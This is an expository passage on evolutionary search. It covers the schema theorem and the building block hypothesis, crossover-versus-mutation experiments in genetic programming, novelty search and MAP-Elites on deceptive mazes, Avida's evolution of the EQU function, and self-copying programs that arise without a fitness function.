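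A population might also store information about which kinds of change tend to help, which would be more useful. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied this with modularly varying goals, which change during a run but share subgoals. Suppose a circuit has four inputs that are each true or false. One goal might be to test whether the first two inputs differ *and* the last two differ. The next goal might replace the *and* with *or*. Both goals need the same two comparisons but combine them differently. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison could switch goals by changing only the final part that combines their results, while a circuit without separate parts might need rebuilding.

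In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and folding RNA molecules under such goals. The evolved populations adapted quickly to earlier goals and to new combinations of the same subgoals.

A circuit that has evolved under changing goals can have a structure in which random mutations often produce useful behavior. Mutation is still blind to the goals, so the knowledge of the task is in the circuit's structure.

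According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, modularly varying goals lead to separate parts only when the goals change at certain rates, and the effect can fail to appear in some types of network. Such parts may also have other causes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) penalized networks for each connection and also got more modular networks, which adapted more easily than those selected for performance alone.

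In the broadest test so far, *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved networks of genes that control how a row of cells develops into a two-dimensional pattern, alternating between two target patterns. Earlier studies had mostly used a single pair of targets, while this one used 105 pairs. Populations that faced alternating targets generally became more robust to mutation and reached higher average fitness, but what they stored varied a lot from one pair to another.

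Petak and colleagues examined 15 of the pairs closely. In two, the share of offspring that were fitter than their parent just after a switch rose over the run, and mutations increasingly produced changes in the places where the two targets differ. In two other pairs, the same network could produce either target depending on the starting state of the cells, so it didn't need a mutation to switch. Some of these networks also produced the correct pattern from new starting states, which suggests that they had come close to the general rule behind the targets. Populations can therefore learn something from goals that share structure, but in many of the experiments they didn't become any better at adapting by the measures used.

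Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that the resemblance between such results and learning is more than a loose analogy. A neural network learns through many small adjustments that improve its performance on examples, and its connections come to store regularities that help it with new cases. In evolution, inherited developmental structure corresponds to the connections, mutation and selection to the adjustments, and past environments to the examples. They suggest that this could help explain how evolution produces designs that look intelligent. The networks that handled new starting states fit this comparison well, but the many populations that didn't become better at adapting show that evolving populations can also experience many environments without learning anything general.

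The structure a population stores in this way partly resembles a goal representation, since it reflects past targets and affects which offspring appear. But it fails the test of changing the goal. Suppose the circuits from the example have evolved under both goals, and the current goal is the one with "or". If the experimenter changes it to "and", the same parents and random numbers still produce the same next batch of offspring. The structure makes both solutions easy to reach but doesn't indicate which one meets the current goal.

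We could also alter the stored structure so that random mutations often produced some third behavior. More offspring would then show that behavior, which would meet part of the test. But if something blocked the usual mutations, nothing in the structure would trigger a search for another way to produce the behavior, as a planner does when its first plan fails. The stored knowledge reflects past tasks but doesn't specify the next one.

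## Does recombining building blocks explain the success?

For a long time, the favorite explanation of why evolutionary search works despite blind variation was that crossover combines parts that have already proved useful. If each parent has solved a different part of a task, a child can inherit both solutions. This happened in the four-program run when x + 1 and x² + 1 combined into the target curve. John Holland gave the idea a mathematical basis in his 1975 book with the schema theorem.

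### The schema theorem

A schema is a template that fixes some positions of a candidate and leaves the others open. Holland's candidates were strings of 0s and 1s. If # marks an open position, the schema ##11###### matches all 256 strings of length 10 that have 1s in the third and fourth places.

A string of length 10 matches 2¹⁰, or 1,024, schemata, because a schema can either fix each of the ten symbols or leave it open. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism and thought it made genetic algorithms efficient.

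The theorem applies when a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Crossover cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps the pieces, and mutation flips each bit with a small, fixed probability. Under these conditions, the theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings will match a schema in the next generation, on average over the random choices. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, states it in a form equivalent to this:

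expected m′ ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − c·d / (L − 1)) × (1 − u)ᵒ

- m is the number of strings that match the schema now, and m′ is the number in the next generation.
- f is the average score of the matching strings and F is the average score of the population, so f/F is the factor by which selection alone multiplies the matching strings.
- L is the length of a string, which leaves L − 1 places to cut. The defining length d is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, so d of those cuts fall between them. If a share c of the strings goes through crossover, the chance of a cut that could break up the schema is c·d/(L − 1).
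- The order o is the number of fixed positions, and u is the chance that mutation flips a given bit. All the fixed bits escape mutation with probability (1 − u)ᵒ.

Suppose the strings have length 10, the crossover rate is 0.7, the mutation rate is 0.01, and a schema with two fixed positions is 20% fitter than average. If the two positions are adjacent, the guaranteed growth factor is 1.2 × (1 − 0.7/9) × 0.99², or 1.08. If they are two apart, the factor is 0.99, so the theorem no longer guarantees growth. If they are at opposite ends of the string, the factor is 0.35.

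The guarantees are therefore strongest for schemata that are short, have few fixed positions and score above average. White defines a building block as such a schema. If the factor of 1.08 held in every generation, the number of matching strings would double in about nine generations.

### Why the theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis

The building block hypothesis is that genetic algorithms succeed by combining building blocks into larger ones, and those into good solutions. According to *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008), it became the default explanation for their success and shaped which questions researchers considered worth asking. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) argues that neither the schema theorem nor Holland's other analyses fully support his claim that simple genetic algorithms can efficiently assemble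 blocks this way.

The formula includes crossover only as a source of damage. It has no term for the chance that crossover joins two blocks, even though this joining is supposed to explain the success.

The theorem also gives only a lower limit on a schema's expected growth, and the true value can be much higher. It assumes that every cut between the fixed positions destroys the match, but a cut does no harm if the other parent supplies the right bit. It also ignores strings that come to match the schema through crossover or mutation. If a quarter of a large population matches the schema with two fixed positions two apart, and the other three combinations of the two bits are equally common and equally fit, the expected growth factor is 1.19, while the theorem guarantees only 0.99.

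The theorem also covers only one generation, starting from a population whose scores we already know. We can't apply its guarantee over and over, because the ratio f/F changes as the population changes. The other bits in the strings that match a schema change, so their average score may rise or fall. Once every string matches the schema, the ratio is 1 and the schema can't spread any further.

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, makes the more basic objection that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm is performing. The theorem is a special case of an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Price's equation splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts, the first due to fitter parents leaving more offspring and the second due to offspring differing from their parents. The schema theorem follows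 if the trait is 1 for strings that match the schema and 0 for all others, and a worst-case estimate replaces the second part.

In the example, selection raises the share of matching strings from 25% to 30%, and crossover and mutation bring it down to 29.6%. The schema theorem allows for a drop to 24.8%. This arithmetic is the same whether the search is about to solve its problem or is making no progress. It would hold even for a score function drawn at random from all possible ones, where no search does better than guessing on average.

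If the trait is the score itself, Price's equation is more informative, because its second part measures how much better or worse children score than their parents. Altenberg points out that people who read the schema theorem as an explanation of success had assumed, without saying so, that parents' and children's scores are correlated. The theorem doesn't establish this correlation, which depends on the problem and on the variation operator.

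Riccardo Poli and others later replaced the inequality with exact equations that count the strings crossover creates as well as those it destroys. White thinks this work answers the main technical criticisms of schema theory. It doesn't settle the building block hypothesis, which he thinks is vague enough to have some true interpretations. He doubts a stronger version, that a genetic algorithm converges on whichever competing schema has the best average score.

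Thornton (1999) argues in *The Building Block Fallacy* that the schema theorem and the building block hypothesis contradict each other. The theorem favors short schemata, but blocks get longer as they combine, for example from length 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. The theorem also treats a schema's fitness as independent of its surroundings, while Thornton reads the hypothesis as requiring blocks to affect one another.

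The point about length is a fair warning, but Thornton treats the theorem's lower bound as a prediction. He concludes that long schemata must decline, but the example above shows that a schema can grow by 19% even when the lower bound on its growth factor is below 1. The hypothesis also doesn't strictly need blocks that affect one another, because crossover could still be useful if each block added its own amount to the score.

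### The Royal Road experiments

In the early 1990s, Holland helped design a test with this property. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland wanted to find out which features of a problem make a genetic algorithm succeed, so in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* they built score functions with blocks laid out in advance. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A string earns eight points for each block of all 1s and nothing for an incomplete block. They chose the name "royal road" because they expected crossover to bring complete blocks together quickly.

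The researchers compared the genetic algorithm with a hill climber that works like the four-step weasel search and flips one random bit at a time. The hill climber needed about 6,200 evaluations on average, and the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000.

The hill climber is fast because it keeps each block it completes. Flips inside an unfinished block don't change the score, so the block changes at random among its 256 patterns until it becomes all 1s. The climber then rejects any flip that would break it. With N blocks of K bits, the expected time is roughly 2ᴷ × N × (ln N + 0.58), which gives about 5,400 for R1.

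The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of hitchhiking. When one string completes a block before the others, selection fills the population with its copies, and the 0s elsewhere in that string spread along with the block. The population then consists of near-copies, so crossover has few different versions of the other blocks to combine.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest then analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm that does beat the hill climber. It generates random strings and saves the first one that has a complete block. Whenever a later string has a block that the saved one lacks, the algorithm immediately adds that block to the saved string by crossover. Each random string has a 1/256 chance of containing any given block, so finding all eight takes on average about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700, strings.

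So combining blocks can be very fast, but the idealized algorithm's advantage depends on recognizing each block when it appears. An ordinary evolutionary search lacks this information about the goal because it receives only a total score, which doesn't identify the block a string has completed. Mitchell and her colleagues went on to discuss how a real genetic algorithm might come close to the idealized algorithm's speed without that information.

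### Why programs are harder than strings

The third position in a bit string has the same role in every candidate, but a branch of a program can end up anywhere in another program and do something quite different there. In *The Trouble Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming*, O'Reilly (1994), working with Franz Oppacher, derived a schema theorem for programs and found the hypothesis's assumptions hard to justify.

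For the target curve x² + x + 1, with the same measure of error as before, the effect of the branch x + 1 depends on the program around it. In x·x + (x + 1), the branch completes the answer and the error is 0. In x·x − (x + 1), the error is 4.00. In 0·(x + 1), the branch has no effect and the error is 2.67. We can still calculate an average score for programs that contain x + 1, but crossover moves the branch into new surroundings in every generation, so the average keeps changing.

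The branch's chance of surviving varies as well. Suppose it hangs directly from the top of a program, and crossover replaces the subtree at a randomly chosen node. The branch is lost or damaged if crossover picks one of its three nodes or the top of the program. The chance of this is about 57% in a program of 7 nodes and about 4% in a program of 101 nodes. A branch can therefore become much safer from one generation to the next just because the program around it has grown. O'Reilly notes that programs change size more or less at random during a run, so a compact block has no reliable protection.

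Some of O'Reilly and Oppacher's arguments apply equally to bit strings, where the worth of two bits can also depend on the other bits. But dependence on context doesn't rule out useful blocks. For instance, a branch that computes x² might be useful in many different programs for fitting polynomials. Experiments are needed to find out whether enough branches are like this.

### Replacing the second parent with a random tree

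A simple experiment can test whether crossover works by combining good parts or just by making large changes. In ordinary crossover, the second parent has been through selection, so its branches may be better than random ones. If that is why crossover works, taking the branch from a new random tree instead should make the search worse. Terry Jones had tried the same substitution in genetic algorithms, and researchers call it headless chicken crossover.

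In *Subtree Crossover*, Angeline (1997) tested two forms of crossover that replace the second parent with a randomly generated program. On three genetic programming problems, both performed as well as standard crossover or better. Angeline concluded that standard crossover is a large mutation whose new material is limited to what the population contains. Three problems with fixed settings can't show that this is always true, but a good second parent clearly wasn't essential in these tests.

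Other comparisons from the period gave mixed results. In his first book, Koza compared runs with and without crossover on one problem and found that crossover helped a lot. In her 1995 thesis, O'Reilly found that simulated annealing with mutation consistently outperformed genetic programming with subtree crossover on her test problems. Sean Luke and Lee Spector compared crossover with mutation on four problems, in two papers from 1997 and 1998, with the equivalent of 36,000 typical runs. The differences they found were small and often not statistically significant, and they warned that the results depended on the settings.

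Settings can bias a comparison of crossover and mutation, since a population size that suits one may not suit the other. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, White and Poulding (2009) tuned each method separately for each of six standard problems. They tried three values of each setting and ran every combination twice, with 19,683 combinations for crossover and 59,049 for mutation. They used the results to estimate the best settings for each method, then ran each tuned method 500 times per problem, allowing about 52,500 program evaluations per run.

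The table shows how often a randomly chosen crossover run would beat a randomly chosen mutation run, with ties counting as half a win. White and Poulding called a difference important only at 64% or above.

| Problem | Crossover beats mutation |
|---|---|
| Fit x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 76% |
| Fit x⁵ − 2x³ + x, with random constants available | 49% |
| Two boxes (find a formula from their measurements) | 54% |
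| Santa Fe ant | 53% |
| 11-multiplexer (three bits select which of eight others to output) | 94% |
| Lawnmower (write a program that mows a lawn) | 59% |

Crossover was clearly better than mutation on two problems, and overwhelmingly so on the multiplexer. On the two-box and lawnmower problems it had a small lead that was probably not due to chance. Mutation was never significantly better. Crossover can help, but the experiment shows that it often adds little, which is hard to explain if combining building blocks is the main reason that genetic programming works.

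On the ant problem, crossover with tuned settings beat crossover with the software's standard settings 74% of the time, a much larger difference than the one between crossover and mutation. An experimenter who tuned only one method could easily have found that method clearly better.

### Mutation alone on programming exercises

In *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018) tried mutation alone on tasks closer to ordinary programming. They used 25 exercises like those in introductory textbooks, such as averaging a list of numbers or counting the vowels in a piece of text. Their system stores programs as sequences of instructions instead of trees and uses lexicase selection. A run counts as successful only if the program also works on test cases that weren't used to evolve it.

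Their mutation operator goes through the parent and has a 9% chance at each instruction of adding a random one before or after it. It then goes through the longer sequence and has about an 8.3% chance of deleting each instruction, so that programs keep roughly the same length on average.

Adding and deleting instructions separately opens up more routes through the space of programs. Suppose the current program is ABC, the target is ADC, and losing either A or C would ruin the program. An operator that replaces instructions has to change B into D in one step. With separate additions and deletions, the search can also go through AC, ABDC or ADBC, and one of those might score well enough to survive.

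Helmuth and colleagues ran each method 100 times per problem. Mutation alone was significantly better than their usual mix of crossover and mutation on 9 of the 25 problems, and never significantly worse. Successful runs rose from 43 to 88 for averaging a list, and from 29 to 62 for finding the last zero in a list.

This doesn't isolate the effect of removing crossover, because the usual mix also mutated much less, changing about one instruction in a hundred. Just replacing instructions at a 9% rate, without crossover, was already significantly better than the mix on six problems. So part of the gain came from mutating more.

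A smaller experiment tests the question more directly. Helmuth and colleagues replaced the new mutation operator with crossover for half of the children. Successful runs fell from 87 to 62 on a text-replacement task and from 88 to 74 on averaging a list, but rose from 38 to 40 on the vowel-counting task. The paper's text describes a decrease on all three, but its figures show this small rise. Crossover was at best no help on these problems, although Helmuth and colleagues acknowledge that a different form of it might do better.

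Helmuth and colleagues also tested whether the search needs a population when it has no crossover. With 1,000 programs in the population, it solved the three tasks in 87, 38 and 88 of 100 runs. With only 10 programs and the same total number of evaluations, it solved them in 7, 0 and 2 runs. A large population can therefore help greatly even when the search never combines programs. The researchers suggest that lexicase selection needs many programs to preserve ones with different strengths.

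### Where crossover provably helps

Mathematical work on running times gives a more favorable picture of crossover. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener introduced a problem called Jump, on which crossover can greatly shorten the search. Candidates are strings of n bits, and the score rises with the number of 1s until only k 0s remain. Further 1s then lower the score, except that the string of all 1s has the best score. A search easily gets down to k 0s, but then has to get past the low-scoring strings to reach the best one.

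Suppose n is 100 and k is 3. Mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/100 has to flip the three remaining zeros and nothing else, which happens about once in 2.65 million tries. Now suppose crossover takes each bit at random from one of two parents, and each parent has three zeros, all in different places from the other's. The parents differ at six positions, and the child has a 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of getting the 1 at all of them.

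This is very close to what the building block hypothesis describes, since each parent has the parts that the other lacks. However, crossover can combine these parts only if the population contains parents with zeros in different positions. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, point out that Jansen and Wegener's proof required an extremely low crossover rate, much lower than people use in practice. The proof relied on mutation to diversify the population first, and then on crossover to combine the parents.

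With a normal crossover rate and no special measures to keep the population diverse, the proven advantage is much smaller. The best known upper bound on the time to solve Jump grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹, compared with nᵏ for ordinary mutation, so the proven speedup is about a factor of n.

Opris and Antipov improved on this with an algorithm that favors parents that differ from each other as much as possible. Mutation occasionally produces a pair that is further apart than any before, and crossover then produces more pairs at that distance, which preserves the new diversity. They prove that, with a suitable population size, the expected time is at most on the order of k × 4ᵏ × n log n. Earlier proofs had mostly treated crossover as a threat to diversity, but here it helps maintain it. The proof covers only this artificial problem, though the mechanism doesn't obviously depend on the problem's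 details.

Crossover can also help where there is no gap to cross. Dirk Sudholt analyzed the case where the score is the number of 1s, so each bit is its own building block. He proved that certain genetic algorithms with crossover are at least about twice as fast as the fastest method that uses only standard mutation. One reason is that when a mutation corrects one bit but spoils another, crossover with a relative can later repair the spoiled bit and keep the correction.

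In the LeadingOnes problem, the score of a string of n bits is the number of 1s before the first 0. Mutation-only methods that treat all positions alike, and 0s and 1s alike, need time that grows at least as fast as n². Standard genetic algorithms also take n² time. Lengler and Offermann (2025), in *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, proved that a modified crossover reduces this to at most about n^(5/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

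Lengler and Offermann's method keeps two strings. It copies only a small random share of the bits from the fitter string to the weaker one, and tries repeatedly until a child improves on the weaker string. Often one critical bit is enough, and most of the differences between the strings remain for later steps. Ordinary crossover would copy about half of the differing bits and so remove half of the differences.

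These proofs show that crossover can be much faster than mutation. They don't show that this is usually true in genetic programming, because they are about bit strings, where a bit keeps its position and meaning when it moves from parent to child.

### Reusing a part instead of recombining it

Koza's strongest evidence for building blocks in programs came from subroutines. In his 1994 book, *Genetic Programming II*, each candidate has a main program and one or more subroutines, called automatically defined functions, that evolve with it. The main program can call these functions repeatedly with different inputs. Koza reported that on problems with a repeated structure, the subroutines greatly reduced the number of programs a run had to try, and that the advantage grew with problem size.

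Parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of inputs are true, shows why. For two inputs A and B, a program can compute (A or B) and not (A and B), which uses each input twice. A program for eight inputs can apply the same test to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of results, and then to the last two results. Without subroutines, the program tree has 127 nodes, counting "not (… and …)" as a single function. With a subroutine for the two-input test, the subroutine has 7 nodes and the main program has 15.

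Once evolution has found the subroutine, a program can call it seven times without evolution having to find it again, and any improvement to the subroutine applies to every call. This strongly supports the idea that useful parts speed up a search, but the benefit comes from calling a part several times within one program, which doesn't require crossover between two parents.

Cartesian genetic programming stores a program as a graph instead of a tree, so one node can send its result to several later nodes. In a recent proof, *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) studied the task of producing the largest number with addition, multiplication and a single constant, within a fixed depth. If the constant is 1, a program can compute 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16, and so on. A tree has to repeat the earlier calculation on both sides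 of every operation, so at depth 10 it has 2,047 nodes. A graph needs only ten function nodes, because each one can use the previous result twice.

For a tree of n nodes, the comparable mutation-only search takes time that grows at least as fast as n log n. Dang and colleagues prove that mutation on graphs, also without crossover, takes time at most of the order of (log n)⁹, which is exponentially faster as n grows.

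The ninth power limits what this proof can guarantee for programs of realistic size. Ignoring the unknown constants, (log n)⁹ falls below n log n only when the tree would have more than ten trillion nodes. The search may be much faster than the guarantee, and Dang and colleagues also ran experiments to complement the proof. The problem is also unusually favorable to reuse, because its solution repeats exactly at every level.

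In Cartesian genetic programming, crossover has a poor reputation, and the standard method uses mutation alone. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) argue in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* that crossover does badly partly because of where it cuts the program. The program is usually stored as a row of numbers, with a few for each node, one for its operation and the rest for its inputs. A cut inside a node can combine an addition from one parent with inputs chosen for a multiplication in the other.

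They tested crossover with and without cuts that split nodes on ten curve-fitting problems, running each method 50 times on each problem. Keeping nodes whole generally gave better results. On x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, for example, it reduced the median error of one crossover method from 0.00082 to 0.00034. Subgraph crossover had the highest estimated chance of producing the best program. It also repairs a connection after the cut so that the pieces from both parents remain in use.

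All the crossover methods also did better on average than the standard mutation-only method, but the comparison isn't fair because they tried ten times as many programs. Over 6,000 generations, the crossover searches made 40 new programs per generation, or 240,000 in total, while the mutation-only search made 4 per generation, or 24,000 in total. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how to do crossover in these graphs, but very little about whether crossover is better than mutation alone.

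### What survives of the hypothesis

The building block hypothesis fails as a general explanation of why genetic programming works. Searches without crossover solve many of the same problems about as often, and sometimes more often. They still select from many variants and rely on children that behave somewhat like their parents, so these two features are better candidates for what the successful searches have in common.

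The evidence supports a narrower claim, that crossover can combine partial solutions and that on some problems this saves an enormous amount of time. This works only if the population contains different partial solutions and they remain useful when crossover moves them. The parents in the Jump example meet both conditions once their zeros are in different places. In the Royal Road runs, hitchhiking removed the variety, and in program trees a branch is often no longer useful in its new surroundings.

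The multiplexer result shows that crossover can matter a great deal for programs too, but White and Poulding didn't establish why it did so well there. It may have combined building blocks, or it may have worked as a large mutation with better raw material. To tell which, an experimenter would have to trace the parts of a successful program back through its ancestors and check whether they were already useful before crossover brought them together.

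## Can a search succeed when nothing rewards the goal?

A candidate can do badly at the task and still be a necessary ancestor of a solution. If every route to a solution passes through such candidates, a search that keeps the best scorers will discard them. Researchers have therefore tried searches that reward something other than the goal, and even searches with no score at all.

### A maze with a dead end

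Suppose programs steer a simulated robot through a maze, and each program scores higher the closer the robot is to the goal when time runs out. The goal is 10 squares north of the start. One corridor leads straight north but ends at a wall after 8 squares. The only route to the goal goes 6 squares west, 10 north and 6 east.

A robot that gets stuck in the dead end finishes 2 squares from the goal. A robot that has taken the first 6 steps of the correct route is 11.7 squares away in a straight line, which is worse than not moving. It must complete 21 of the 22 steps to outscore the robot in the dead end. By then, selection will probably have filled the population with programs that drive north.

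This is deception, in which better-scoring candidates lead the search away from the solution. The robot that has gone 6 squares west is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate that can lead to the solution whether or not it scores well.

Scoring the robots by their distance from the goal along the corridors would remove the deception, because the robot in the west is 16 steps away and the one in the dead end is 30. But the experimenter needs to know the way through the maze to write that score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that experimenters usually face this problem, and that it gets worse as goals become more ambitious. If a two-legged robot earns points for distance, evolution may get stuck on falling forward as far as possible, which doesn't lead to walking.

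### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's alternative is novelty search, which replaces the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behavior is. It works like this:

1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behavior. In the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. Find the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of past ones.
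3. Compute the candidate's novelty as the mean distance to those neighbors, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the behavior to the archive.
5. Choose the most novel candidates as parents, and vary them as usual.

In the example maze, suppose five robots finish in the places below, the archive is empty and k is 2.

| Final position | Distance to the goal | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
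| Start | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 north | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 north | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 north (end of the corridor) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 west | 11.7 | 7.2 |

The robot in the west has the worst distance and the highest novelty. Once several robots have finished there, that spot is no longer novel, and the search favors robots that go somewhere else. The archive keeps a record of the dead end, so the search doesn't reward it as new again after abandoning it.

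Lehman and Stanley first tested novelty search on neural networks that steered a robot. In the harder of two deceptive mazes, novelty search found a network that reached the goal in 39 of its 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal found one in 3 of 40. On a walking task with 50 runs per method, robots produced by novelty search traveled 4.04 meters on average and 13.7 meters at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 meters for a search that rewarded distance.

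They built those two mazes to be deceptive, so the test in their 2011 paper is more informative. It used genetic programming on 360 randomly generated mazes. The programs could turn, move forward, check for a wall ahead and check whether the goal lay roughly ahead. For each maze, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search, ordinary fitness-based search and a control that chose parents at random, ten times each. Each run used 500 programs for up to 600 generations.

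Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the other two methods, and its lead extended beyond the easy ones. It also benefited more from extra generations. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route got longer, and few mazes with a shortest route of more than 80 steps were reliably solvable by any of them. So novelty search coped better with deception but still had trouble reaching a particular distant place.

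Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, found that novelty search again beat the search for the goal across four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones. A variant that rewarded behavior for differing from predictions based on recent generations did at least as well as novelty search and was faster on average.

The best-known example outside robotics is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by picking the ones they liked. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that users evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When the researchers made that picture the target of an automatic search with the same algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each all failed to reproduce it.

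The comparison is uneven, though, because the skull was one of many pictures and people recognized it after it had appeared, while the automatic search had to reproduce that exact picture. Picbreeder's users were also often frustrated when they set out to evolve a particular kind of picture. The result is good evidence that resemblance to a picture can be a poor guide to reaching it, but it doesn't show that a search without a target would find any picture chosen in advance.

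### Bringing the score back in

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a good candidate once it has found one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) points out that novelty search can't exploit the rewards it finds. For example, if novelty is measured by final position, two robots that finish in the same place are equally novel even if one uses half the energy.

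MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps an archive of the best candidate found for each kind of behavior. The experimenter divides the possible behaviors into cells, such as the squares of a maze. The computer mutates candidates from the archive, runs the mutated versions and finds the cell each one belongs in. A new candidate is stored if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

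MAP-Elites therefore uses the score only to compare candidates that do roughly the same thing. If the score rewards low energy use, a robot that uses a lot of energy to reach the far corner stays in its cell until another robot gets there with less. Robots in the dead end cannot replace the robot 6 squares west of the start, because they belong in other cells. When the score is closeness to the goal and the cells are final positions, candidates in the same cell have almost the same score, so the score has little effect and MAP-Elites mostly explores.

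### Rewarding simpler functions

Another way to preserve stepping stones is to reward other tasks alongside the target task. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, a simulated world where programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. They started each population from a handwritten program that could only copy itself.

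A program got extra computing time if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Programs had only one logical instruction, "nand" (not both), and EQU requires using it at least five times, coordinated with other instructions. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

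| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The drop from 46% to 34% in the second row could be due to chance, but the zero in the third clearly is not. When only EQU was rewarded, selection did not favor the simpler functions from which EQU could be built, and the large reward for EQU had no effect until some program could already perform it.

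Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent. It took 111 mutated steps to reach EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that damaged version. When the researchers undid the damage in the first program that could perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Selection against poor candidates therefore does not always remove a stepping stone before the search can use it, but this kind of luck can get a search past only one harmful step, when it would need to get past 21.

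The rewards for simpler functions are partial credit, much like the credit Cramer gave to programs that could partly multiply. But the researchers didn't need to know which functions would lead to EQU. They rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one, and the populations reached EQU in different ways. None of the eight simpler functions was present in all 23 programs that gave rise to EQU.

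Avida still rewarded the goal itself, so it doesn't show that a search can succeed without such a reward. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing, usually because it broke something else. The other rewards got the populations close enough to find EQU, and the reward for EQU then helped them keep it.

### Copying programs with no score at all

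Avida has no fitness function that ranks candidates, but the researchers did decide which functions earned computing time, and they wrote the first self-copying program. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did neither. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, then repeated three steps:

1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
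2. Run the result as one program for a limited number of steps. Its instructions can overwrite any part of it.
3. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.

Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. They move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a loop. At first, programs mostly damage each other at random. But if one happens to contain a loop that copies the whole program onto its partner, the partner becomes a second copy, and both can then copy themselves onto others.

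In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. No procedure scored the programs. The copiers spread because they made more of themselves, so selection began when they appeared.

Whether copiers arise depends on the language. The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and saw no copiers arise in billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write for it took 60 bytes. No copiers arose in a variant of SUBLEQ either, although a copier there can fit in 25 bytes. When the researchers added a handwritten copier in either language, it often took over.

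*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in a population of Lisp programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues claimed that copiers arose in their soup mostly because programs interacted and rewrote themselves, rather than by chance. They found that copiers took over just as often without random mutation, but in only 3 of 1,000 runs that were too short for much interaction.

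However, they could detect copiers only after a takeover. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, built a detector that tests each program separately. It runs the program against random partners five times in a row, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the bytes survive. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first copier appeared.

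| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Starting from equally likely bytes, the soup is about six times faster than guessing. Guessing with better-chosen bytes is up to 53 times faster than the soup (the paper gives 25, which would fit a count of interactions instead of programs). These bytes were chosen using knowledge about copying. For example, a byte of 64 makes it easy to place the two pointers one program length apart, so that a copy lands in the right place.

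Copiers still need interaction to take over, since programs that never meet can't spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from assembling longer pieces out of pieces it had already copied, copiers appeared but didn't take over. Their results correct the 2024 explanation of where copiers come from, but the finding that copiers arise and spread without a fitness function still stands.

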